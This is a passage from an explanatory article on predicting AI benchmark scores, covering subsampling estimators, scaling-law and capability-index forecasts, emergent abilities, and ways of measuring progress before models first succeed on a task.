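The study compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, each with question-by-question results for at least 84 models. The methods had access to the full results of some models, called source models. For the remaining target models, they had access to results on only 50 questions, from which they estimated the score on the full benchmark. The simplest method used the average score on 50 random questions as the estimate.

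In one version of the experiment, the researchers divided the models into source and target models at random. In the other, the source models were the weakest half and the target models were the best 30%. The table gives the average error, in percentage points, of five methods.

| Method | Similar target models | Stronger target models |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 50 random questions | 4.8 | 4.6 |
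| Regression on 50 random questions | 2.9 | 13.6 |
| Principal component analysis | 3.7 | 14.9 |
| Item response theory combined with clustering | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Average with a correction for question difficulty | 3.3 | 4.0 |

Regression reduced the error for similar models by 37% on average across the benchmarks, but roughly tripled it for stronger models. Only the last method in the table still beat the plain average overall, and its advantage fell from 30% to 13%.

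A simplified example shows why regression fails. Suppose the source models average 40% on the full benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A sample of 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so part of any unusually high or low sample score is probably luck. The best prediction therefore moves the sample score towards 40%, keeping only a fraction of its distance from the average:

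$$\frac{10^2}{10^2 + 7^2} \approx 0.67$$

For a model that scores 50% on the sample, the regression predicts about 47% on the full benchmark, which is sensible if the model comes from the same group as the source models. But for a much stronger model that scores 90% on both the sample and the full benchmark, it predicts only about 74%, because it treats much of the model's real superiority as luck.

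Regression on individual questions also gives a weight of zero to any question that every source model fails, because that question can't help distinguish better source models from worse ones. A stronger target model then gets no credit for solving it, even though solving such questions may be the clearest sign that the model is stronger.

The method that still worked, augmented inverse propensity weighting, uses the source models differently. It predicts whether the target model would solve each question, and uses those predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample:

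$$\text{estimate} = \bar{s} + \left(1 - \frac{n}{N}\right)\left(\bar{p}_{\text{untested}} - \bar{p}_{\text{tested}}\right)$$

Here s̄ is the target model's average on the n tested questions, N is the number of questions in the full benchmark, and each p̄ is the average predicted result for either the untested or the tested questions. If the predictions are uninformative, the two p̄ values are about equal and the estimate is close to the plain sample average. A poor prediction model therefore harms the estimate less than it would in ordinary regression.

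Zhang and colleagues found that nearly all the methods became less accurate as the questions that target models got right differed more from those that source models got right. BenchPress shows a similar pattern. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used it to predict the scores of the newest third of their models from three known scores each, and the errors were larger when they fitted it to the oldest third than to the middle third.

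The two studies reach different conclusions but are compatible. Zhang and colleagues estimate a benchmark score from some of that benchmark's own questions, while BenchPress uses scores on other benchmarks. A random sample of questions gives an unbiased estimate without using any other models, so a more elaborate method can easily do worse. BenchPress does need other models, because it can't estimate a score on a sixth benchmark from scores on five others without data on how the benchmarks are related.

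The studies also differ in how close the target models are in ability to the source models. BenchPress could usually use scores from recent models of similar strength to predict those of the 27 new models in its test. In the harder experiment by Zhang and colleagues, the methods could not use the fifth of the models that lay between the strongest source model and the weakest target model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos do not claim that BenchPress can predict a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models alone, and they consider methods based on scaling trends better suited to that problem.

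## Forecasting the scores of future models

A forecast of an unreleased model's benchmark scores must start from something people can project in advance, usually training compute or release date. One-step forecasts predict a score directly from that quantity. Two-step forecasts first use it to predict an intermediate measure of capability, such as training loss, the first principal component of many scores, or a position on a capability index. They then predict the score from that measure.

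### One step or two

Let t be the release date or the logarithm of training compute. A one-step forecast fits an S-curve to past scores y:

$$y = \sigma(at + b)$$

A two-step forecast fits a straight line for the intermediate measure z, and then an S-curve from z to the score:

$$z = ct + d, \qquad y = \sigma(ez + f)$$

Suppose the best model today has a value of 166 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and the record rises by 14 points a year. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 180 and a slope of 0.15, that model should score 11%. In a year the record should reach 180, which gives an expected score of 50%. A year later it should reach 194, which gives 89%.

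Substituting the line into the S-curve gives y = σ(ect + ed + f), which is again an S-curve in t. The two methods therefore predict the same kind of curve and differ only in the data used to fit it. A benchmark introduced last year has only a year of scores, too few to estimate how fast they rise. The index has several years of history, so it gives a better estimate of the pace of progress, and the benchmark's own scores are needed only to estimate how the benchmark relates to the index. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) also fitted the line only to record-setting models, but the S-curve to all models.

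The disadvantage is that each step has its own error. If the predicted capability typically misses by ε_C and the conversion to a score by ε_S, and the two errors are unrelated, the total is about

$$\sqrt{\big(\alpha\,p(1-p)\,\varepsilon_C\big)^2 + \varepsilon_S^2}$$

where α is the benchmark's slope and p the predicted score. With a slope of 0.15, a capability error of 4 index points and a conversion error of 5 percentage points, a predicted score of 50% would typically miss by about 16 points. A predicted score of 90% would miss by about 7, because the curve is flatter there. The errors may also be related. If a new training method speeds up progress on the index and makes models unusually good at the target benchmark, both errors push the forecast the same way. They then add up in full, to 20 points in the first case.

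### Forecasts from training loss

Early forecasts used training loss as the intermediate measure because it falls regularly with scale. Pimpale and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Lukas Finnveden, who used OpenAI's published results for eight sizes of GPT-3 to extrapolate the scores of larger models. Finnveden sorted the benchmarks into 11 categories and rescaled the scores so that 0 meant random guessing and 1 meant the best possible result. He then fitted straight lines and S-curves relating these scores to loss, and used scaling laws to estimate how much compute each further drop in loss would take.

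Scores in most categories improved at similar rates, but scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and a set of questions written to fool language models hardly moved until the largest versions. Finnveden guessed that models would come close to the best possible scores after training compute had grown by a factor of 100,000 to a million.

Finnveden later added Google's PaLM, and in 2023 PaLM 2 and GPT-4. By then he had switched to the Chinchilla scaling law, which predicted faster progress from the same scores because it describes a more efficient way to use compute. GPT-4's training used an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations, about 60 times as many as GPT-3's. GPT-4 had comparable results on only four of the benchmarks. It did better than predicted on one, worse on two and about as predicted on the fourth, so its average was on the trend. Finnveden thought this result might even be slightly disappointing,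 since GPT-4 should have benefited from better algorithms and fine-tuning as well as from more compute.

The relationship between scale and average score therefore held up well over nearly two orders of magnitude, although four benchmarks are a small sample. The estimate of how much compute it would take to master the benchmarks looks less reliable. Ho and colleagues expect that OpenAI's o1, from late 2024, would answer almost every question correctly on WinoGrande, one of the four. The largest training runs had by then grown only about a thousandfold since 2020, assuming fivefold growth a year.

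David Owen tested this kind of forecast more systematically for Epoch AI in 2023. He collected scores on MMLU and BIG-Bench, a large set of varied tasks, for 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. The models spanned five orders of magnitude of compute. He converted each model's estimated loss into the compute needed to reach that loss with the best balance of parameters and data. He then hid the models with the most compute, fitted an S-curve to the others and compared its predictions with the hidden scores.

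Predictions of average scores across a whole benchmark were off by 6 percentage points on average when made one order of magnitude ahead. Errors grew as the forecasts extended further. Scores on single tasks were harder to predict. Errors were below 10% for more than half of the tasks but much larger for some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

Forecasts of an average score are more accurate than forecasts of single tasks in large part because unrelated errors partly cancel. If forecasts for 25 tasks each miss by 15 points, and the misses are unrelated, the forecast for the average misses by only about 3 points (15 divided by the square root of 25). Errors that all the tasks share do not cancel, so a change in how developers train models could still make the forecast for the average wrong.

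Owen put human level on BIG-Bench at 80% and projected that models would pass it at around 6 × 10²⁵ training operations, with a 90% chance of passing it by 5 × 10²⁶. Such projections have become harder to check because most frontier developers no longer publish their training compute. In a later backtest on six benchmarks, Pimpale and colleagues predicted frontier models' scores directly from compute with a typical error of 12 points. That is twice Owen's error for average scores, although their measure gives large errors more weight.

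Developers can get cleaner data by training their own series of models with the same method and different amounts of compute. *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024) used such a series to predict the average error on 17 tasks for models trained with more than 20 times as much compute. Predicting task scores required fitting to models trained with more compute than predicting loss did, probably because even a tiny model's loss is informative, while its task scores may be no better than guessing.

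A related method, the model ladder, also starts with a series of small models. Its intermediate measure is the probability that a model assigns to the correct answer of a multiple-choice question. That probability can rise from 5% to 20% while a wrong answer remains more likely, so it can show improvement when the score doesn't. The method works only for multiple-choice tests. For a test in which the model writes a program or a number, it is unclear which intermediate measure to use or how to convert it into a score. Fitting the score directly to compute requires no intermediate measure, but it works only if the small models already solve some of the problems.

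### Observational scaling laws

Training a series of models is expensive, so a developer can usually afford only a few sizes. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, instead used models that other people had already trained. These come in families, such as the three sizes of Meta's Llama 2. Compute alone predicts scores poorly across families because some developers get much more capability from the same amount. Ruan and colleagues therefore related compute to a few measures of capability, and then related those measures to the score they wanted to predict.

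They start from a model's errors on standard benchmarks. If B_im is the error of model m on benchmark i, they assume that

$$B_{im} \approx \gamma_i \cdot S_m$$

Here S_m is a short list of numbers describing the model's capabilities, and γ_i gives the weight of each capability in benchmark i. Principal component analysis provides both. Within a family f, the capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C_m:

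$$S_m \approx \theta_f \log C_m + \nu_f$$

The error E_m on some more complex task then follows an S-curve:

$$E_m \approx h\,\sigma(\beta \cdot S_m + a)$$

The weights β and the constant a are specific to the task. The parameter h, which must lie between 0.8 and 1, allows for a score above zero at the bottom of the curve.

Only θ and ν differ between families. This reflects the method's central assumption that families differ in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, but the same capabilities lead to the same scores in every family. If one family needs 10²² operations to reach a certain S and another needs 10²³, models from the two families that have reached that S should do equally well on any further task. When S includes several capabilities, the method can represent a family that is stronger at coding than at general knowledge, but it can't represent a strength that the standard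 benchmarks don't measure.

To test the assumption, Ruan and colleagues collected scores for 77 base models from 21 families. The eight benchmarks covered general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming, truthfulness and languages other than English. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance in scores, and the first three explained about 97%. The first was roughly an average of all the benchmark scores, the second emphasised mathematics and programming, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within families, compute explained more than 90% of the variation in the first component. Such a high figure is unsurprising, because many families have only a handful of sizes and a larger model is nearly always better.

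The method can also express any model's capability as the compute that a Llama 2 model would need to match it on a given task:

$$\log \bar{C}_m = \frac{\beta \cdot S_m + a - b}{w}$$

where w and b are the slope and intercept of the line fitted to the Llama 2 models. On a similar comparison, Microsoft's Phi models look far more efficient than the rest. Ruan and colleagues think this is probably because the count leaves out the compute used to generate Phi's synthetic training text.

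Ruan and colleagues tested whether weak models could predict the results of strong ones. They generally fitted the curves to the 47 models trained with no more compute than the smallest Llama 2, about 8.4 × 10²² operations, and predicted the other 30. The tasks they predicted included four that earlier researchers had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. Many of the 47 models were nearly perfect at arithmetic, so for those two tasks the researchers quartered the compute limit. They also removed GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from the standard benchmarks.

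The predictions were accurate, and much better than predictions from compute alone. In some cases, the fitted curve predicted roughly where scores would start to climb, even though the models used to fit it had scored only slightly above chance. Having dozens of models helped, because a steep but smooth rise can look like a jump when only five model sizes are available.

To test predictions of agent scores, Ruan and colleagues used models trained to follow instructions and held out the top 10% on each of two benchmarks. The held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, and only GPT-4 on AgentBoard. The predictions were close even though these models scored more than 10 points higher than any used in the fit. But with so few held-out models, this is weak evidence that agent scores are predictable in general. Programming ability had a large weight in both fits.

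The researchers also published their curves in May 2024, before seeing the models that would test them. By September, 20 new models had come out, including the 405-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, and the predictions had held up. Publishing predictions in advance guards against choosing a method because it fits the known results, but this test covers only four months.

Researchers can also use these forecasts to judge whether a technique will still help stronger models. Ruan and colleagues fitted one curve to models' GSM8K scores with ordinary prompts and another to their scores when they wrote out their reasoning. The curves correctly predicted that written reasoning would help stronger models more. Using 12 well-chosen models gave nearly the same result as using all 47, so small research groups can afford the method.

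All these predictions relied on the stronger model's own scores on standard benchmarks. Predicting GPT-4's result as an agent, for example, required its scores in programming and general knowledge. The method can therefore extrapolate to stronger models only after someone has built and tested them. A forecast for a model that doesn't exist yet also has to predict S. The line relating compute to capability can predict S for a larger model in the same family, but Pimpale and colleagues point out that it would underestimate later families that use compute more efficiently. Ruan and colleagues add that their method does not account for test questions in the training data or for differences in efficiency within a family.

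### Forecasts from release dates

A model's release date reflects both growing compute and improving methods, and it is public even when the developer reveals nothing else. Pimpale and colleagues compared forecasts based on release date with forecasts based on compute. For each, they predicted scores in three ways: directly, through the first principal component, and through the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, which is calculated from people's choices between two models' answers.

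The backtest used 38 models and six benchmarks. The researchers divided the models by release date into four roughly equal groups. They fitted each method to the oldest group and predicted the next, then fitted it to the two oldest and predicted the third, and so on. When they predicted a benchmark from the principal component, they calculated the component without that benchmark. The table shows the typical error for frontier models, in percentage points.

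| Method | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Directly to the score | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through the Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The intermediate step reduced the error in three of four cases. In the fourth, which went from compute through Elo, it made the forecast much worse. The ranking is uncertain because each test group had few frontier models and some covered only two months. For the same reasons, the backtest provides little evidence about forecasts a year or more ahead.

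Pimpale and colleagues made their own forecasts by predicting Elo rating from release date, then benchmark score from Elo rating. The principal component had done slightly better, but they used Elo because nearly every frontier model had a rating, while many lacked the benchmark scores needed to calculate the component. They forecast scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, and RE-Bench, which tests machine-learning research and engineering. A score of 1 on RE-Bench matches human experts.

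Agent scores depend heavily on the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with the researchers' simple scaffold and 62% with the best public one. The researchers therefore made separate forecasts for a simple scaffold and for the best public scaffolds. For RE-Bench, results were available only from relatively simple scaffolds.

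| Benchmark | January 2026, simple setup | January 2026, best setups | Date of a high score | 95% interval for that date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 | October 2025 to September 2027 |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 | April 2026 to April 2029 |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | not available | 1 in December 2026 | August 2025 to May 2033 |

The dates for the first two benchmarks apply to the best setups. With the simple setup, the researchers expected scores on SWE-bench Verified to reach 90% only in January 2028.

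Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026, was within two points of the highest ECI value at the time. It scored 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified, according to *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*. That is about six points below the forecast for the best setups, which is a good result for a forecast published a year earlier. The true gap may be smaller, because Google's models tend to be relatively weak at coding and another developer's model could have scored higher.

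Pimpale and colleagues had worried that their forecast would be too low, because they had fitted their curves mostly to models that improved through more initial training, and models trained to reason at length might do better. One possible reason for the shortfall is that their forecast assumed a ceiling of 100% for SWE-bench Verified. If some of its problems are faulty or nearly impossible, scores will level off sooner than the curve predicts.

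### Projections from the capability index

Most benchmarks reach their ceiling within a few years, so a long forecast needs a measure that can keep rising. Ho and colleagues projected their own capability scale, on which the highest score had been rising by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Extending that trend for three years gave a score of about 4.4 by October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5. They used the scale's past relationship with METR's time horizon, which measures tasks by how long they take people, to convert the projected score into a horizon of 17 weeks (interval 2.6 to 30 weeks).

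Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have scores on both the original scale and the index that Epoch AI now publishes, so they can be used to convert the projection. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was at 1.81 on the original scale and is at 130 on the index, while GPT-5 was at 2.65 and is at 150, so one unit on the original scale equals about 24 index points. Converted to the index, the projection is a rise of about 13 points a year, reaching roughly 192 in October 2028. The conversion is approximate, partly because Epoch AI has since adopted a new statistical method, which Barry (2026) describes in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*. But it puts GPT-4 at 125 and o1 at 141, close to their current values of 126 and 143.

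By this projection, the record should have reached about 165 or 166 by October 2026. That month, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 both scored 166, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The projection was therefore on track after the first of its three years. Epoch AI puts the pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, slightly faster than the rate used in the projection.

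A forecast depends heavily on its starting date. Ho and colleagues found that the same method would have slightly underestimated the following year's progress if they had used it in September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The gap is larger over a longer period. Models without reasoning training improved by about 6 points a year, and extending that pace from Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024 gives 142 for June 2026. The actual record that month was Claude Fable 5's 162. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.15 and a difficulty of 142, a model at 142 would score 50% and a model at 162 would score 95%.

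A correct forecast of the index can still lead to a wrong prediction for a particular benchmark. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a general value of 166, but 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. For benchmarks with a slope of 0.15, a forecast from the general value could be up to 15 percentage points too low in mathematics and up to about 7 too high in software engineering. Ho and colleagues note that extrapolating a benchmark's own scores may work better if those scores depend heavily on strengths in specific areas.

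The index values also change slightly as new results come in. Lee puts Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, two points lower than Mantell and Stewart do. At 14 points a year, two points are less than two months of progress.

Predicting useful work from the index is harder. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI's staff gave six models tasks from their own jobs. The two models in the title now have the highest index values, but neither they nor the other four met the standard the staff expect of an employee. A forecaster who had predicted their index values exactly would still have needed separate evidence about how those values relate to such work.

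### Starting above the floor

Every method here uses existing scores to estimate how scores on a benchmark rise with capability. If the existing scores are all near the floor, many different curves fit them. Suppose the best model has an index value of 166 and scores 1% on a new benchmark. With a slope of 0.3, the benchmark's difficulty would be about 181, and models gaining 14 points a year would reach 50% in just over a year. With a slope of 0.15, the difficulty would be about 197 and reaching 50% would take more than two years. With a slope of 0.08, as on the machine-learning benchmark WeirdML, it would take about four years.

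A second score can narrow this down considerably. If the next model has a value of 173 and scores 5%, the slope is about 0.24 and models should reach 50% at around 185. But on a test with 100 questions, the two scores represent only one and five correct answers, so one lucky answer would change the estimate a lot.

Owen's backtests showed the same problem. Scores can climb so steeply that weak models alone give little indication of what will happen far ahead. The tasks that Ruan and colleagues predicted successfully had looked like sudden jumps, but some of the weaker models already scored slightly above chance on them. If every model scores zero on a benchmark, even an exact forecast of compute, loss or the capability index would not be enough to predict when scores will start to rise, because fitting a curve for that requires some models that already score measurably above the floor.

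## Why the arrival of an absent ability is hard to date

Suppose the best model scores 140 on a capability index and solves none of a new benchmark's 100 tasks. A steep curve centered just above 140 can give the same expected benchmark score under the item response formula as a shallow curve centered far above it. The table shows how much the predicted arrival dates can differ if the best model's index score rises 15 points a year.

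| Slope | Difficulty | Expected score today | Chance of solving 0 of 100 | Time until the best model reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 1.8% | 16% | 3 months |
| 0.4 | 150 | 1.8% | 16% | 8 months |
| 0.2 | 160 | 1.8% | 16% | 16 months |

In every row, the slope times the gap between capability and difficulty is −4, which gives an expected score of 1.8%. A model with that chance on each task has a probability of 0.982¹⁰⁰, or about 16%, of failing all 100. A score of zero is equally likely in all three cases, so it isn't evidence for one over another. These cases aren't extreme. With WeirdML's slope of 0.08, the difficulty would be 190 and the wait 40 months.

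The true success rate could also be far below 1.8%, because failing all 100 tasks makes a rate above 3% unlikely but sets no lower limit. If the model would solve one task in 10,000 and the slope is 0.2, models are about three years away from a score of 50%.

Scores from later models will narrow the range, but perhaps too late to be useful. When the best model reaches 144, it should score 4% on the shallowest of the three benchmarks, 8% on the middle one and 50% on the steepest, where the first informative score appears at the same time as the ability.

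### Does a task's last gain predict its next one?

A forecaster who can't tell from a benchmark's own scores how they will rise with model size might try to use other tasks instead. If some tasks are easy for AI and others hard, the easy ones should improve faster each time models grow, so a task's last gain should help predict its next. Alyssa Vance tested this in *Is AI Progress Impossible To Predict?* (2022), using published scores for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla and Google's PaLM.

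Vance measured how much each BIG-Bench task improved from a small version of Gopher to the 7-billion-parameter version, and how much it improved from there to the full 280-billion-parameter version. The correlation between the two gains was about zero, both across these tasks and across the subjects in MMLU. A task's improvement on Gopher also did not predict its improvement from Gopher to Chinchilla. For PaLM, the gain from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters explained 4% of the variation in the gain from 62 billion to 540 billion. Vance concluded that recent improvement on a task has "exactly zero predictive power" for the next improvement.

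This seems to contradict the strong correlations between benchmarks, but the two findings are compatible, as an invented example shows.

| Task | Small model | Medium model | Large model | First gain | Second gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| W | 10 | 20 | 50 | 10 | 30 |
| X | 10 | 20 | 30 | 10 | 10 |
| Y | 10 | 40 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| Z | 10 | 40 | 50 | 30 | 10 |

Across the three models, every pair of these tasks has a correlation of about 0.85 or higher, and every task ranks the models in the same order. Yet the correlation between the tasks' first and second gains is zero. W and X each gained 10 points in the first step, then W gained 30 in the second and X gained 10. Y and Z each gained 30 points in the first step, then Y gained 30 in the second and Z gained 10.

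Score levels correlate because larger models do better on all four tasks. Vance's comparison removes that shared rise and leaves only the differences between tasks. Someone who knew the first gains in this table could correctly predict that the second gains would average 20 points, but not which tasks would beat that average.

### Noise, large steps and few models

Commenters on Vance's post suggested several reasons why a real pattern might not show up in the data, including noise. Many MMLU subjects have only about 100 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about 5 points. Vance replied that noise should make the correlation negative. The medium model's score is used to calculate both gains, so if that score is too high by chance, the first gain looks too large and the second too small.

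Suppose true gains vary between tasks with a standard deviation of τ, a task's first and second true gains have a correlation of ρ, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of s. The measured correlation is then

$$r = \frac{\rho\tau^2 - s^2}{\tau^2 + 2s^2}$$

If the tasks don't really differ (τ = 0), r is −0.5. Vance did find a negative correlation among the smallest versions of Gopher, whose scores were close to random guessing. In Vance's simulation with 60 tasks, noisy scores seldom gave a correlation of exactly zero.

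However, the formula also supports a commenter's reply that a measured correlation of zero implies some real persistence. With random errors of 5 points and true gains that vary by 10, a true correlation of 0.25 would show up as zero. Vance had considered this kind of cancellation and thought it unlikely to happen in every dataset, but the results were not all exactly zero. Another commenter found a positive correlation in PaLM's scores, especially after converting them to logits. Vance tried logits on Gopher's scores and still got zero.

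The steps between models were also very large. The second step, from the 7-billion-parameter version to the full Gopher, was a 40-fold increase. If scores on a task climb from 10% to 90% as models grow tenfold, a climb that starts at 7 billion parameters ends at 70 billion, entirely within the second step. A climb that starts at 0.7 billion ends by the time the second step begins. A task shows large gains in both steps only when the middle model is partway up the curve, which will be rare if curves are steep and start at unpredictable sizes. Models closer together in size would show more of each climb.

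Vance answered that if scores had been levelling off near 100%, using logits should have changed the result, and that few scores were above 90% anyway. This answer addresses ceilings better than floors. Vance tried to correct for guessing on MMLU by subtracting 14 points, the lowest score of any model on any subject, but no adjustment can recover differences between models that are all guessing. A commenter used the scores of three smaller models, which had done little better than chance, to predict the largest model's score on each MMLU subject. The smaller models' scores explained only 8% of the variance.

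The objection from Gwern, who writes about AI and machine learning, is the hardest to answer. The results on dozens of tasks all come from the same few models, so the sample is smaller than it looks, and anything peculiar to one training run can affect every task. Vance replied, correctly, that the division into tasks isn't arbitrary because questions within a task are much more alike than questions from different tasks, but this doesn't increase the number of models.

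The analysis suggests that a task's gain over one large step is a poor guide to its gain over the next, and someone trying to date an absent ability doesn't have even the first gain to work from. Results from three model families can't show that progress is unpredictable in general, and the S-curves that Ruan and colleagues later fitted to dozens of models predicted single tasks well. One commenter also took the analysis as a sign of fast takeoff, because its results would be consistent with abilities going from absent to nearly complete over a narrow range of cost.

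### Emergent abilities and harsh scoring

In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues used the term "emergent abilities" for abilities that smaller language models lack and larger ones have. They argued that researchers could not predict these abilities by extrapolating from the smaller models. In 2023, Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many of the apparent jumps came from how researchers measured performance. Some scoring rules gave no credit for nearly correct answers, and some tests had too few questions to detect a low success rate.

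If a calculation has a ten-token answer and a model gets credit only when every token is right, its chance of getting credit is p¹⁰, where p is the chance of getting each token right and errors are assumed to be independent.

| Chance for each token | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |
| 99% | 90% |

As the chance of getting each token right rises from 50% to 70%, the score hardly changes. As that chance rises from 80% to 99%, the score goes from 11% to 90%. A graph of scores against model size would therefore show a jump even if accuracy on single tokens had improved steadily.

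The jump still matters to anyone who needs the whole answer, since a bank balance with nine correct digits out of ten is wrong. Forecasters can use the smooth measure to anticipate the jump if they know which quantity to follow and how it converts into success.

That conversion can be difficult even on multiple-choice tests. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) studied five model families on twelve such benchmarks. At each stage of the scoring, it measured how closely a model's result on each question followed the model's training compute.

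Scoring starts with the probability the model assigns to the correct answer among everything it could write. For about 90% of the questions in ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, the logarithm of this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute. The next stage divides the probability by the total for all the listed options, and the share of questions with a correlation that high fell to about 40%. The share fell further in the final stage, which marks the model right only if the correct option has the highest probability.

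Multiple-choice scores become less predictable mainly because they also depend on the probability a model gives each wrong answer. Suppose a small model gives the correct answer a probability of 2% and the likeliest wrong answer 1%. A medium model gives them 10% and 12%, and a large model 40% and 20%. The probability of the correct answer rises with each increase in size, but only the small and large models choose it. To predict the scores, a forecaster also needs to know how the probability of each wrong answer will change.

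Schaeffer and colleagues found that using the Brier score, which reflects small improvements, did not restore the link with compute. The score measures how far the probabilities of all the options are from the ideal of 100% for the correct one and zero for the rest, so it also depends on the wrong options. The researchers think it may be possible to find scaling laws for the wrong answers too.

Steady improvement can underlie a sudden jump in scores, as argued in the reply to Wei and colleagues. But the date of the jump may also depend on other quantities that nobody is tracking, which would make it hard to forecast.

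### Chance differences between training runs

Some jumps have causes other than the scoring. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compares training runs that are identical except for their random seed, which determines the network's starting values, among other things. In one case study, which used artificial tasks, models had to handle longer sequences than they saw in training. The runs formed separate clusters, with some models much better than others, even on a continuous measure with no pass mark. But the training losses of 80 language-model runs formed a single smooth cluster, with no sign of such a division.

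*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) investigated the cause using Pythia, a set of small open language models, with ten training runs at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Abilities appeared abruptly, at unpredictable points in training, when a model learned the attention patterns a task requires, which determine the earlier words it draws on. The paper also describes earlier evidence that models of the same size can solve a task reliably or fail it entirely depending on the random seed, and that larger models are more likely to succeed.

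Suppose 10% of training runs produce an ability at the smallest model size, 50% at the next and 90% at the largest, and a developer trains one model of each size. The developer has a 10% chance of first seeing the ability at the smallest size, 45% at the middle size and about 40% at the largest, and about a 5% chance of not seeing it in any of the three. Developers who followed the same recipe could therefore accurately report different thresholds for their own models.

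The success rate in this example rises smoothly when averaged over many training runs, but nobody trains a frontier model ten times to measure that average. Even with a perfect forecast of the average rate, the date of the first success would depend partly on chance.

It is unclear how much this matters for the largest models. Pythia's 410 million parameters are a tiny fraction of a frontier model's, and if larger models nearly always acquire an ability, the seed makes little difference. Developers also train their models a good deal further after the initial phase, which could add a skill the model did not learn in that phase.

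### Measuring progress below the floor

A model that never finishes a task may still be getting closer, and the simplest of several ways to detect this is to give partial credit. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, in which a complete attack has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts and averaging 22 steps across all ten.

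Suppose that all 32 steps are equally hard and that the first failure ends the attack. A model that completes the attack 30% of the time must then succeed at each step 96% of the time, and it would average 18 steps, not far from Mythos Preview's 22. On the same assumptions, a weaker model that averaged ten steps would complete the attack about 6% of the time. Ten attempts by that model would more likely than not all fail, but partial credit for the steps it completed would show that it was close.

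The calculation fails if one step is much harder than the rest. A model that can do the first 31 steps but not the last would seem close to completing the task, yet could remain unable to do so for years.

Another approach is to sample answers from a small model until one is correct, which gives a measurable success rate even when an ordinary test would show zero. Hu and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*. Before training a model with 2.4 billion parameters, they used the success rates of smaller models to predict how well it would write code, and their prediction was off by 0.05%.

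In the opening example, extra attempts by an older model would help distinguish the three benchmarks. Extra attempts by the best model would not, because its success rate is 1.8% on all of them. A model at 130 should succeed about once in 1.2 million attempts if the slope is 1, once in 3,000 if it is 0.4 and once in 400 if it is 0.2. With 100 attempts at each of the 100 tasks, we would expect no successes in the first case, about three in the second and 25 in the third. A forecaster could use those counts to estimate the slope before any model had scored above 2%.

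This method assumes that the S-curve keeps its shape at very low success rates and that repeated attempts at the same task are independent. A model that lacks necessary knowledge may fail every time. The method also requires short attempts that can be marked automatically. Ten thousand tries are practical for short programming problems, but not for projects that take hours and need a human judge.

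Fine-tuning, or extra training on the task itself, can also bring out an ability early. Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found that fine-tuned models begin to beat random guessing at a smaller scale than models without fine-tuning. They varied the number of fine-tuning examples and used the pattern to estimate the scale at which the ability would appear without fine-tuning. In tests on four benchmarks, including MMLU and GSM8K, they could in some cases use only small models to predict correctly whether models with up to four times as much training compute would have the ability.

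If training compute grows fivefold a year, a factor of four in compute gives about ten months' warning. The method needs suitable training examples, which are easy to find for school mathematics but may not exist for something like a year-long research project.

Evaluators can also track progress on shorter tasks to estimate when models will manage longer ones of the same kind. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* describes such an estimate by the AI Security Institute for cybersecurity tasks, measured by how long they take human experts. In November 2025, the institute estimated that the length of task models could complete with 80% reliability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend too. Going from one-hour to 20-hour tasks takes 4.3 doublings, which is 35 months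 at the first rate and 20 months at the second. The revised rate therefore moves the date by more than a year, even though models already had measurable scores.

### From 2.5% to 41% in thirteen months

Two benchmarks that were very hard when introduced show how differently scores can rise from near zero. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 freelance projects in fields such as architecture, game development and data analysis. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours, and some took more than 100. Human judges compare an AI agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

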